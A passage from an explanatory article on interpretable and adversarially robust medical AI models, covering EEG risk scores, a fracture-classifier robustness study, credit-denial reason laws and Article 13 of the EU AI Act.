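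The arithmetic of a readable score is easy to check, but its inputs can depend on concepts that even experts find hard to judge. In the data that Barnett and colleagues used, two raters chose the same EEG pattern, out of six, only 52% of the time on average. Several of these patterns also earn points in 2HELPS2B. A reader who mistakenly sees one could raise a score from 0 to 1, and the recommended monitoring from one hour to 12. Struck and colleagues cite evidence that readers agree well when they use the standard terminology, and they encourage hospitals to train staff in it.

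Checking the model's concepts also takes time. If a radiologist spent six seconds on each of ten concepts per scan, reading 100 scans would take an extra hour and 40 minutes. Under that pressure, many people would accept the model's values without checking them and lose the benefit of being able to change them.

### Models that are both robust and explained

A hospital might want a model that resists attack and gives its staff useful explanations. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) studied both properties in classifiers that detect broken bones in X-rays. They took six networks that others had trained on everyday photographs, five of them robust and one ordinary, and retrained only the last layer of each. A multi-step attack with a limit of 4/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 93.5% to zero and the best robust network's accuracy from 99.2% to 87.0%.

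Najafi and colleagues then compared the networks' attribution maps with the areas a clinician had marked as relevant, and concluded that robust networks give explanations closer to clinical reasoning. They call this proof, which is too strong because only one person made the annotations and the networks differed in design. The maps are also post hoc, and comparing them with a clinician's markings measures their plausibility.

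To learn whether such a model helps in practice, researchers would have to record the diagnoses staff make when using it with and without its explanations, on both ordinary and attacked images. The clinician trials described above measured accuracy, confidence or trust when no one was attacking the model, so they cannot answer this question.

### What the law asks for

Some laws require reasons whether or not they improve decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific reasons or offer to provide them on request. Lenders have long used points-based scores similar in form to 2HELPS2B, and these scores make the reasons easy to find. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against them can check whether it happened, which is useful even if the explanation doesn't change the lender's decisions.

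Article 13 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. Once it applies, providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, limitations and need for human oversight. If the system can provide information relevant to explaining its output, the instructions must describe that ability.

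The article requires a result but doesn't prescribe a method. A provider could use a readable model, add a post hoc explanation to an opaque one or, where the output is simple, rely largely on clear instructions. The article also doesn't explicitly require a trial showing that people decide better with the explanation, so a hospital that wants this evidence may have to ask the provider for it or run the trial itself.
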